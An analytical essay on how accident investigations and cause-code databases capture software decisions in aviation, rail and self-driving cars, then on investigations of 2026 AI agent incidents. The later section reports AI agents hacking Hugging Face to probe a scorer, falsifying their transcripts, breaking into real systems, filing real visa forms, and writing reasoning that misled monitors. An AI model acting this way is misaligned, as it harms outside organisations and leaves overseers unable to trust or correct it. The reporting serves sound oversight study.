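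The recall also loses detail as a database entry. *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus*, a 2025 copy of the entry, lists the component as "Electrical System". A search by component would therefore group a wrong decision about when to drive on with faulty wiring.

### Incidents after the fix

The school district in Austin, Texas, uses cameras on its buses to film passing vehicles. By late January 2026 it had documented 23 illegal passes by Waymo cars, and a spokesperson said the passes had continued after the recall, according to Education Week (2026).

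On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that most of the school bus incidents came after Waymo said it had completed the fix. NHTSA will also assess what caused these later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and notes that the total incident count is hidden.

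Without that total, "most" does not show that the fix failed completely. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, while almost a year passed between then and the query. If NHTSA had counted 45 incidents in those two months and 55 in the next nine months of school, most would have come after the fix. But the monthly number would have fallen from about 22 to about 6, so the remedy would have helped, though not enough.

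The later incidents may also have had a different cause. A recall fixes the fault that the manufacturer has found, and a car can pass a school bus for other reasons.

### The remote worker who answered "No"

On 23 January 2026, the NTSB opened an investigation into an incident in Austin, which it described in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus.

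The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, where people advise the cars. After a fourth car had passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove on past the extended stop arms and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

The car was empty, so there was no driver to blame, but the agent had still made a mistake in answering. If the board listed that answer first among the causes, the incident would count as human error.

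The test from Qantas Flight 72 applies here too, because the agent's answer was bad input and the software acted on it. To judge how well the software handled that input, investigators would need to know what the car's sensors had detected about the lights and stop arms, and whether the software could reject an answer that contradicted the sensors. They would also need to know what the agent could see and how long the agent had to reply. These questions concern Waymo's design of the whole arrangement, including the agent's role. A statement of cause could cover that arrangement, while a recall of the driving software might not.

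In March 2026 the NTSB had not determined a probable cause and was still investigating this and similar incidents in Austin, with Waymo and the school district as parties to the investigation. It then began looking into another illegal pass of a school bus, which happened on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the board to follow its usual timetable and issue the final report between early 2027 and early 2028.

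## Do cause categories hide algorithmic decisions?

The US recall database files Waymo's school bus fault under "Electrical System", and the NTSB's statement of cause for Tempe begins with an inattentive operator. Either entry would make it hard for a researcher to find the computer's decision. The two cases fit the suspicion that algorithmic decisions are classified as mechanical failures or human error. However, the reports may describe the algorithms well enough, with only the codes omitting them.

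### The cases side by side

The table compares 13 events. Three of the codes are published. ICAO's *Safety Report* (2020) gives the code for the Ethiopian crash, the ATSB's web page gives the one for Qantas Flight 72, and the recall database gives the one for Waymo. Codes with an asterisk are the author's own, based on each scheme's definitions. The rail codes follow the US cause codes, although neither railway reports under that scheme. The road codes follow the "critical reason" in NHTSA's crash survey.

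| Case | What the computation got wrong | Where the board mentions it | Database code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Metro, 2009 | Commanded 55 mph towards a train that the track circuits had stopped detecting | Main cause, as the result of failed modules | Faulty signal equipment* |
| Cambrian line, 2017 | Stopped passing on speed limits while the screen still showed them | Causal factor | Vendor's error in computer design* |
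| Qantas 72, 2008 | Used a false angle of attack and lowered the nose | Contributing factor | Control - Other |
| JetBlue 1230, 2025 | May have moved the elevators because of corrupted data | Possible contributing factor, in a preliminary account | SCF-NP* |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | Repeatedly trimmed nose-down because of one false sensor | Contributing factor | SCF-NP* |
| Ethiopian 302, 2019 | Same as Lion Air | Main cause | SCF-NP |
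| Tesla, Williston 2016 and Delray Beach 2019 | Did not detect a crossing lorry | Not in the statement of cause (a finding for Williston) | Lorry driver's decision* |
| Tesla, Mountain View 2018 | Steered out of its lane towards a barrier | Main cause | Driver inattention, or unspecified vehicle failure* |
| Ford, San Antonio 2024 | Did not respond to a stopped car | Contributing factor | Driver inattention* |
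| Ford, Philadelphia 2024 | Registered a stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact | Findings or narrative only | Driver inattention* |
| Uber, Tempe 2018 | Dropped a pedestrian's tracking history at each change of label, then delayed braking | Findings or narrative only | Driver inattention* |
| Waymo, 2025 | Gave clearing a bus's path priority over staying still | No board statement yet, but described in the recall | Electrical System |

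Boards have finished investigating 11 of these events. In seven, the statement of causes includes what the computer did. The four exceptions are Williston, Delray Beach, Philadelphia and Tempe, all crashes in which a person was supposed to be watching the road.

A human backup does not explain the omission by itself, because signallers on the Cambrian line and pilots of the 737 MAX were also supposed to catch the computer's error, and the boards still listed the software. However, the signallers' screen showed nothing wrong, and the pilots had no cockpit indication that MCAS was moving the stabiliser. In the four road crashes, by contrast, the NTSB judged that the person could have seen the hazard by looking ahead.

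Thirteen events are too few to estimate a rate, and they are not a random sample. Most became well known because somebody traced the software's part in them. If a report never mentioned an algorithm that mattered, the accident could not appear in this table, so the selection favours the view that reports describe algorithms well.

### Filed with broken parts

The second 737 MAX crash is the best published example of an algorithm's action being classified under a category that sounds mechanical. ICAO put the crash in SCF-NP, the category for failures of aircraft systems other than the engines, although the MCAS flight-control software worked as Boeing had designed it. This classification is consistent with the category rules, which count software errors as system failures and exclude such failures from the loss-of-control category when they make an aircraft uncontrollable.

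The choice had a large effect on the year's statistics. In 2019, six fatal accidents on scheduled flights killed 239 people, 157 of them on the Ethiopian flight. ICAO prioritizes five "high-risk" categories, which include loss of control but not SCF-NP. These five accounted for 29% of the deaths. If ICAO had also coded the Ethiopian crash as loss of control, their share would have been 95%, and deaths from loss of control would have risen from 26 to 183.

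Other coders seem to have disagreed about this crash. ICAO also publishes a joint count with the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. That count lists five accidents under loss of control. According to a note, ICAO's own group had put one of them under SCF-NP and another under icing. The SCF-NP accident is presumably the Ethiopian one.

Regulators had grounded the MAX fleet long before ICAO published these statistics, so the category code did not delay the response. A misleading category would probably matter more for a software fault that caused many minor events, none serious enough for a full investigation.

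One cause category in a NASA study, "manufacturing/design", could cover both a badly made bolt and a badly chosen control rule. The study, *Causal Factors and Adverse Events of Aviation Accidents and Incidents* (Reveley, Briggs and colleagues, 2011), examined 370 US commercial accidents from 1988 to 2003 that involved a failure or malfunction of a system or component. Improper maintenance was a cause in 35% of them. Among the 15 accidents on larger airlines that involved flight controls or structure, "manufacturing/design" was a cause in 40%.

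Reveley and colleagues also analysed voluntary incident reports from 1993 to 2008. They list flight management computers among the most frequent "component failures", along with engines and hydraulic systems. Some of these computers may have broken down and others may have computed the wrong thing, but both would count as component failures.

The Washington Metro collision only partly supports the suspicion that the label "mechanical failure" hides algorithmic decisions, because the train-detection modules really had stopped detecting trains. JetBlue's first diagnosis, a broken computer, supports it more strongly.

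### Filed under human error

Aviation researchers have often divided accidents into those caused by people and those caused by machines. *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, a report on a scheme for classifying human error, is typical. It compares accidents due "solely to mechanical failure" with those due "at least in part to human error", and cites studies that implicate human error in 70% to 80% of civil and military aviation accidents.

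This comparison is lopsided because a single human mistake puts an accident in the human group, while the mechanical group includes only accidents with no human mistakes. If software gives a wrong command and a pilot reacts late, the accident counts as human error, however large the software's part was.

The first explanation given for an accident is sometimes human error. Ding (2024) describes the August 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker, in which ten sailors died. The US Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Navy's own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment.

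Readers can also infer a human mistake from a short description that doesn't state one. In its list of accidents in 2018, which the Flight Safety Foundation reproduces, Boeing wrote that "control of the airplane was lost" on Lion Air Flight 610 and that it hit the sea. Boeing may have written this before KNKT published its report. The description is accurate, but many readers would picture a pilot mishandling the aircraft.

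The code for Qantas Flight 72, "Control - Other", has a similar problem. It appears to belong to the ATSB's operational group, which is for occurrences that "involve a human element", although the ATSB found no fault with the crew's responses.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the passengers. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator takes the blame for an accident despite having had limited control over the system. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it. Elish argues that control is now spread over many people and machines, while people still think of responsibility as belonging to the person nearest the accident.

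Elish's idea has two parts: the person had little real control, and they took most of the blame. The Tempe crash clearly fits the second part if being named first in a statement of cause counts as blame, but it fits the first only partly. An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash, but attention fades during long monitoring, so she had less control in practice than Uber's procedures assumed.

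The Philadelphia driver fits Elish's argument badly, since she was drunk and speeding. The MAX pilots had little control once MCAS had moved the stabiliser far enough, but neither the Indonesian nor the Ethiopian board named them as the main cause. Investigators also did not count the Washington train operator or the Cambrian signallers among the causes, though both would have been easy to blame. Safety boards therefore do not always name the nearest person as the main cause. Elish also considers blame in the press and the courts, which may be harsher than a board's report.

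*State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a research review, reaches a compatible conclusion. It recommends looking beyond individual error to the failure of whole systems.

### Reports that describe what the codes lose

The aviation cases mostly support the view that cause codes omit information found in the reports. The reports on Qantas Flight 72 and Ethiopian 302 both list the software among the causes, but neither published code identifies it. The Waymo recall is a similar example outside aviation.

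For the four road crashes, information is lost before coding begins. The NTSB's statement of cause for Tempe omits the one-second delay, so a coder working from that statement would miss it, however good the list of codes was. The full report does describe the delay.

In these cases, the cause codes tend to omit aircraft software, and the board's statements of cause tend to emphasize the driver over the driving software. The US rail list is better in principle because it has codes for computer design errors. Those codes would help classify the Cambrian line case, but would help less with Washington, where the probable cause cites failed modules.

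### What larger samples show

Michael Holloway of NASA and Chris Johnson of the University of Glasgow tested a related belief, that investigators usually blame an individual and stop there. Their paper, *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, covers 114 major NTSB reports from 1996 to 2004 on aviation, rail, road, shipping, pipelines and hazardous materials. Each of them split the official causes and contributing factors into separate items and sorted the items without seeing the other's results.

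Johnson and Holloway used the same basic method on smaller samples. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents* reports their results for shipping and summarises their earlier aviation work. The figures below combine causes and contributing factors, and the ranges show the difference between the two analysts.

| Sample | Individuals | Organisations | Equipment | Other |
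|---|---|---|---|---|
| 114 NTSB reports, all modes | 31–32% | 49–50% | 16–17% | 2–3% |
| 26 NTSB aviation reports | 37% | 48% | 12% | 3% |
| 27 Canadian aviation reports | 50% | 22% | 20% | 8% |
| 22 NTSB shipping reports | 27% | 53% | 17% | 3% |

The Canadian sample includes more private pilots and small aircraft, so organisations had fewer chances to contribute to the accidents. Of the 114 NTSB reports, only 15 or 16, depending on the analyst, cited individuals without also citing an organisation. This is good evidence against the belief that the NTSB usually cites only the people closest to the accident, at least in its major reports.

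The results also help explain why other researchers quote much higher figures for human error. In the 21 road reports, human error made up about a third of all causes but appeared in about 70% of the reports. A researcher who counts accidents with any human error will therefore get a much larger figure than one who counts each cause separately.

We can learn much less about algorithms from these studies. Holloway and Johnson sorted causes into nine categories, including human error, company, equipment failure and design, but had none for software. They then merged design with equipment failure and manufacturing under "Equipment". A wrong algorithm and a snapped cable would therefore be in the same column of the table above. The reports also date from 1996 to 2004, long before drivers could buy cars with Autopilot or BlueCruise.

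Under such a scheme, analysts can classify an algorithm's actions as an equipment problem, as they did for one Canadian accident. While an airliner was approaching to land, a taxiing aircraft probably distorted the radio signal that marks the descent path. The autopilot followed the distorted signal and raised the nose. In *‘Systemic Failures’ and ‘Human Error’ in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports*, Johnson and Holloway report that one of two analysts classified this as an equipment failure and the other as a problem of equipment design. Both analysts were experienced in safety-critical systems and worked from the same few lines of text.

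The two analysts also disagreed about aircraft design across the 27 Canadian reports, with one finding three contributory design factors and the other finding 11. Much of the difference came from 1998, when one saw design flaws and the other saw the management failures behind them.

Fewer studies look directly at software. *Software contributions to aircraft adverse events* (Favarò, Jackson and colleagues, 2013) reconstructed five aircraft accidents and incidents and plotted how the software interacted with sensors and other systems. It found that false sensor readings often triggered dormant defects. In some cases, a feature that engineers had added to reduce one risk contributed to an accident in conditions they had not considered. The Airbus A330's 1.2-second memory and Uber's one-second braking delay both fit that description.

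Favarò and colleagues also challenge the usual definition of software failure as a program not meeting its requirements. Their cases show that a program can meet its requirements and still put an aircraft in danger. An investigator who used the usual definition could truthfully write "no software failure" about MCAS, and someone coding the report by cause might then leave the software out.

Foreman, Favaro and Saleh therefore replace "software failure" with "software contribution" in *Analysis of Software Contributions to Military Aviation*. This term lets investigators record the software's role without first deciding whether it broke a requirement. They apply it to two US Air Force accidents and examine which operating conditions triggered the software's contribution. Neither study gives a rate, since both cover only a few accidents selected for software involvement.

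Prokop (2023), in *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace*, offers a larger set. It contains 47 incidents since 1962, of which 87% come from aerospace and the rest from fields such as medicine and electricity supply. Prokop included an incident if the software behaved unexpectedly and might have produced a better outcome if engineers had written it differently. The main results are:

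- **Type of error:** the software gave a wrong output in 87% of incidents and stopped producing any output in 13%.
- **Missing code:** in 36%, additional code could have prevented the incident.
- **Location of the error:** it was in the program's logic in 62%, in stored data in 15%, in sensor input in 15% and in operators' commands in 9%.
- **Restarting:** this would have cleared the problem in only four of the 47.

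Judging by these figures, anyone who looks for software problems by searching for crashed computers will probably miss most of them. Prokop adds that the software in all 47 incidents arguably "performed exactly as programmed". But the percentages cover only known software incidents, so they cannot be used to estimate how often investigators overlook software.

Even this scheme can shift attention away from the algorithm. It gives Qantas Flight 72 and the 737 MAX crashes the same codes and locates the error in "sensor input". Yet the Qantas computers also had two good readings, and the MAX had a working sensor on the other side. Prokop acknowledges that input handling could count as program logic, but separates the two because engineers test them differently. The scheme also classifies six of the seven sensor-input incidents as preventable with additional code.

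Prokop also codes both as "unknown-unknowns", meaning that the engineers could not reasonably have foreseen the problem. Prokop calls this category highly subjective, as the MAX illustrates. The label is defensible for Qantas but hard to accept for the MAX, since KNKT thought a detailed analysis could have exposed the reliance on a single sensor.

### Leveson's objection to the word "failure"

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that software does not fail the way physical parts do. Engineers can often estimate how likely a part is to wear out or break, but a program does not wear out. Given the same inputs and stored data, it normally does on the day of an accident what it did in testing. Leveson traces most software-related accidents to wrong or incomplete requirements, so a program can be very reliable and still be unsafe if engineers did not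 work out what it should do in some situation.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander illustrates this. According to *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), a blog summary of a paper by Leveson, the best guess is that the software interpreted spurious signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The lander fell and was destroyed. In that case, a search for a broken engine would have found no fault.

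In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson proposes treating accidents as the result of inadequate control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process, receives feedback about it and relies on a model of its current state. If the model is wrong, a sensible rule can produce a dangerous command. Control can be inadequate in four ways:

- **A necessary command is missing.** The Cambrian server did not send the speed limits.
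- **A command is unsafe.** The Qantas computers lowered the nose in level flight.
- **A command comes at the wrong time.** Uber's software delayed braking for a second.
- **A command stops too soon or lasts too long.** MCAS could keep trimming nose-down for more than nine seconds.

The same analysis applies to the people and organisations that oversee the machine. For example, Uber's managers controlled how operators worked but rarely watched the videos that would have shown distraction. Investigators do not have to choose between the software and the human at the start, so they can ask what each controller should have done, what information it had and why its control was inadequate.

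Explaining accidents as inadequate control works well for investigating one accident but less well for counting many. Almost any crash involves inadequate control by somebody, so a database with that as a main category would put nearly every crash in it. Coders would also have to judge what adequate control would have looked like, often with hindsight and without the evidence that a full investigation collects. If a worn brake pad causes a crash, a mechanic can also work out what to look for more quickly from "component failure" than from "inadequate control", even if poor control of maintenance explains why nobody replaced the pad.

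### The case for coarse codes

People have long wanted to compare accidents systematically. *A Look at Aircraft Accident Analysis in the Early Days*, by Holloway and Johnson, traces one American method to a 1928 report, which its creators revised in 1930. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* has appeared every year since 1969 and now uses the same international categories as ICAO. Such a series is useful only if a category means much the same thing from year to year.

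Adding a category can easily make accident counts hard to compare across years. If coders had introduced a category for automation in 2018 without recoding earlier accidents, its count would have risen from zero that year even if automation had caused just as many accidents before. Researchers could mistake that rise for a real increase in accidents caused by automation.

Coarse codes also make very large studies possible. In *An Application of CICCT Accident Categories to Aviation Accidents in 1988-2004*, Evans (2007) sorted 26,117 US accidents into the international categories. People reviewed many of the complicated cases, but a computer program did most of the sorting from codes already in the NTSB's database, which avoided years of reading every report closely.

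Broad categories also have the advantage that coders agree on them more. In Holloway and Johnson's study of 114 reports, the two analysts' shares for each of the four broad groups differed by only one percentage point. Their results differed more in the finer categories. For the 21 road reports, one analyst found design causes in nine and the other in 13. A category for "wrong decision by an algorithm" would require an even finer judgement, so coders might well disagree about it more often.

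However, similar totals can hide disagreement about individual accidents. Two analysts could each assign ten accidents to equipment and have none in common. Broad categories can also produce agreement by leaving out whether an algorithm was involved. The two analysts of the Canadian autopilot case chose different categories, equipment failure and design, but both would go under "Equipment" in the broader scheme. The results would then show neither their disagreement nor the evidence that an algorithm was involved.

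Multiple coding avoids some of this loss. If coders record both a system failure and a loss of control, researchers can find the accident under either category. The international rules prevent this for aircraft that become uncontrollable, but Evans deliberately ignored that rule and kept the code for loss of control in every case. Evans could then separate losses of control that followed a system failure from those that followed bad weather or had no earlier event. This was possible because the NTSB's database still held the more detailed codes.

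A coarse code can also serve as an index to the reports. *Why System Safety Professionals Should Read Accident Reports* (Holloway and Johnson, 2006) argues that reading the reports helps people in the field separate myths from reality. Reading every report is practical for a small set of accidents. If each report took an hour, one researcher could read the reports on all 370 accidents in the NASA study in about nine working weeks and pick out the software problems by hand.

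The same study also covers 7,732 less serious incidents, which would take nearly four years at that speed. Many of those records are probably too short to show what a computer did. Most road crashes have no board report, only a police form. If the officer did not write down that the car braked by itself, rereading the form will not reveal it.

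## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 were investigated

The fullest accounts of the AI agent incidents of 2026 came from the companies that had built the agents, or from researchers those companies had given access. A police crash form, by contrast, is filled in by someone who does not work for the carmaker. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as running programs or using websites. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, Anthropic's models entered real systems during tests, and an Anthropic model filed visa applications on a live government site. No safety board covers such events, so each developer largely decided who would investigate and what they could see.

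### The inquiries into the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its agents could break into practice targets, and it intended them to work in isolation from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages anyway, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and datasets.

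OpenAI ran the main investigation itself. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists the security company CrowdStrike among the advisers OpenAI engaged to validate key findings. For a separate study of the agents' behaviour, OpenAI brought in Wijk and Cotra from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research.

The three researchers worked from seven agreed questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and their earlier activity in training. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI staff revealed at a security conference that the activity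 in training had begun in May.

The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the planned fixes were adequate. If the Indonesian board had worked under similar terms, it could have described every MCAS command on Lion Air Flight 610 but could not have investigated how Boeing came to rely on one sensor.

OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit, but the researchers eventually spent six days on site. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in this selection, OpenAI supplied for the third visit nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. By the end of the six days, the researchers had substantially expanded and revised their report.

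The researchers' work changed the public account of how many agents attacked Hugging Face and why. People had previously believed that one or two agents were involved, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, as The Decoder recounts, but the researchers concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the automatic scoring worked.

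That difference affects the remedy. Protecting the answers better could stop agents from stealing them, but it would not remove the test's impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken in the required way, and the researchers found that agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to fool the scorer. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, besides strengthening isolation and monitoring, OpenAI is changing its training to teach agents to stop when a task is broken or impossible.

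OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the outside report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. The researchers took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Unlike a board with legal powers, they depended on being invited, and they admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting and editing decisions. They stood by their conclusions.

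*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, says such voluntary inquiries produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

### Four incidents and two explanations at Anthropic

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own records, as it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Among 141,006 test runs it found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described the tests as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in a test environment from Irregular, an outside partner, had left the connection open.

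Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the search and published its findings within a week. By then it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

It had missed one incident, from January 2026. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, so preparing for an outside inquiry improved the evidence before the inquiry began. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

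In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. The company argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. TechSpot reports that it later called the incidents a "failure of operational security" and admitted that the models were not "perfectly aligned".

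By September the explanation had changed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the models' conduct misaligned, meaning that they did not behave as the company wants. The assessment describes biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

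The models behaved quite differently. Claude Mythos 5, despite strong signs that it was on the real internet, published malicious software that ended up on 15 outside systems. An internal research model checked whether its surroundings were real and at first drew the wrong conclusion. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company but assumed, without checking, that it was part of the exercise. A database code for "misaligned behaviour" would group all three cases together.

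### The visa applications

In another test, a Claude model had to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It did this 20 times, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August. The applications were incomplete, and the department had processed none of them.

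Anthropic investigated these cases itself and published the results on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It had already briefed the White House and notified the agencies concerned. It named no organisations and gave fewer details than it otherwise would have, both because the agencies asked it to and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their websites. It considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. The State Department's statement that nobody had compromised its systems is one of the few parts of the account that come from outside Anthropic.

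The title's phrase "unintended model actions" describes an event rather than a cause. So does "control incident", the term in new federal guidance for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's controls. Both terms resemble an occurrence category such as loss of control in flight. They would help somebody find the visa case in a database, but would not explain why the model responded to a failed practice page by using the real one.

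Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). That should prevent a repeat in such tests, but it does not help customers whose agents need web access.

Anthropic was slow to detect at least one related incident. A Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company noticed it only in late September. If Anthropic had caught the first visa application in May, it might have prevented the 19 in August.

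### Misconfiguration or misalignment

The two explanations for Anthropic's four incidents lead to different repairs:

| Cause recorded | Likely remedy | What somebody relying on it alone would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | Isolate tests from the internet, check connections in advance, monitor runs as they happen and set stricter rules for partners | A model may carry on despite signs that its targets are real, including in places where it is supposed to have internet access |
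| Misaligned behaviour | Change the training, remove training tasks that reward such conduct and test for it before release | Some tests had an open connection that neither company noticed, so the next model could run into it too |

Misconfiguration is the easier cause to verify and fix. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. By 31 August 2026, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company had tightened its test environments, monitoring and requirements for partners. A company that can prevent a break-in by closing a connection should do so without waiting to understand the model.

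But a case in Britain shows how little that label would cover. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes. An investigator looking for a misconfigured connection would have found none. (The institute no longer allows internet access as standard in such tests.)

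The distinction between bad input and bad handling applies here, as it did to Qantas Flight 72. The statement that there was no internet access was bad input, and Mythos 5 handled it badly, since the model had plenty of evidence that the statement was false. Under the ATSB's definition, both the misconfiguration and the model's conduct would probably be contributing factors.

Even together, the labels "misconfigured" and "misaligned" don't cover some decisions about how the models were run. The instructions never told the models which systems they were allowed to attack, and nobody was watching the runs closely enough to intervene. Anthropic acknowledged both points in July. It also ran the models without the safeguards it adds to released products, to measure the models' full abilities. RAIB would probably list decisions like these as causal or underlying factors.

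### Running the same model again

Anthropic's staff restarted copies of a model from a chosen point in a transcript, changed the evidence they were given and observed whether they behaved differently. This is close to returning a flight crew to the moment before a mistake, which air crash investigators cannot do, although they can put other pilots in a simulator.

According to the July account, the internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, and Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. That finding did not hold up when staff ran the model again from points in the same transcript, where it continued the attack most of the time. A single recorded run could not have shown this, because even a model that stops in only one run out of ten looks responsible if that is the run recorded.

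The method also revealed a difference between the other two models. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when staff added clues that nobody had authorised it. Clearer signs of a real target made little difference to Mythos 5, which acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models caused harm less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates that concerned Anthropic. They caused harm only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which is true in a reconstruction, so they might behave better or worse on the real internet.

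Investigators also need access to a model to re-run it. OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and restricted the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, so Wijk and colleagues could not query it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. These measures were a sensible way to contain a dangerous system, and they did not delete the model, but they prevented the most informative experiment.

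### Written reasoning and altered records

Many AI models write out their reasoning as they work, which developers call a chain of thought. Investigators can read it somewhat like a cockpit voice recording, and it is usually the quickest way to find out what a model was trying to do. In July, Anthropic relied on the chain of thought of Mythos 5, which had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and took this to be what the model believed.

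Later tests cast doubt on Anthropic's claims about Mythos 5's beliefs. When staff showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when staff told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Analysis of its internal activity weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model had written.

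Unreliable reasoning can also mislead automatic monitors. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

In the OpenAI case, agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. The researchers found only small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out falsification that left no trace. Car crash investigators do not normally have to check whether the car altered its own data, although a data module can fail to save a crash, as one of Ford's did.

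The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Unlike the NTSB's party system, which relies on the manufacturer's engineers, this investigation relied on the product itself for some of the fact-finding. The model made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They found no specific case of it lying, but were not confident that they would have detected one.

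### Evidence in the developer's hands

The affected organisations can provide some independent evidence. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts supported that date. In the Anthropic cases there was much less to compare. Victims who had not noticed an intrusion could hardly contradict the company's account of it, and only the company had the transcripts, the models and the training records.

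Anthropic has since opened up more of this material. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It gave a fair reason for not publishing everything: some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

Terms for outside reviews can differ considerably, as they did in METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data and could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose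 any redactions and whether they affected its findings. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but it publicly disagreed with Anthropic by saying that they might already have crossed a warning threshold.

Anthropic signed a separate agreement with METR for the four break-ins, in time for the September assessment. The agreement gave METR wide access to transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. METR does not seem to have published its findings by early December.

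### What the companies cannot settle about themselves

Both companies deserve credit. OpenAI let outsiders into an ongoing investigation and gave them more data when they asked. Its disclosure also led Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic then told organisations about intrusions they had not detected, released the Mythos 5 transcript and replaced an explanation that favoured its model with a less favourable one. Ford, by comparison, responded to the NTSB's findings by pointing out that nothing in BlueCruise was defective.

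Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm from the published account that its search was complete. Its first search missed an incident. For the second, the company used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, so it relied on its own model to find its own models' misconduct. That may well have been the only practical method, and the result may be right.

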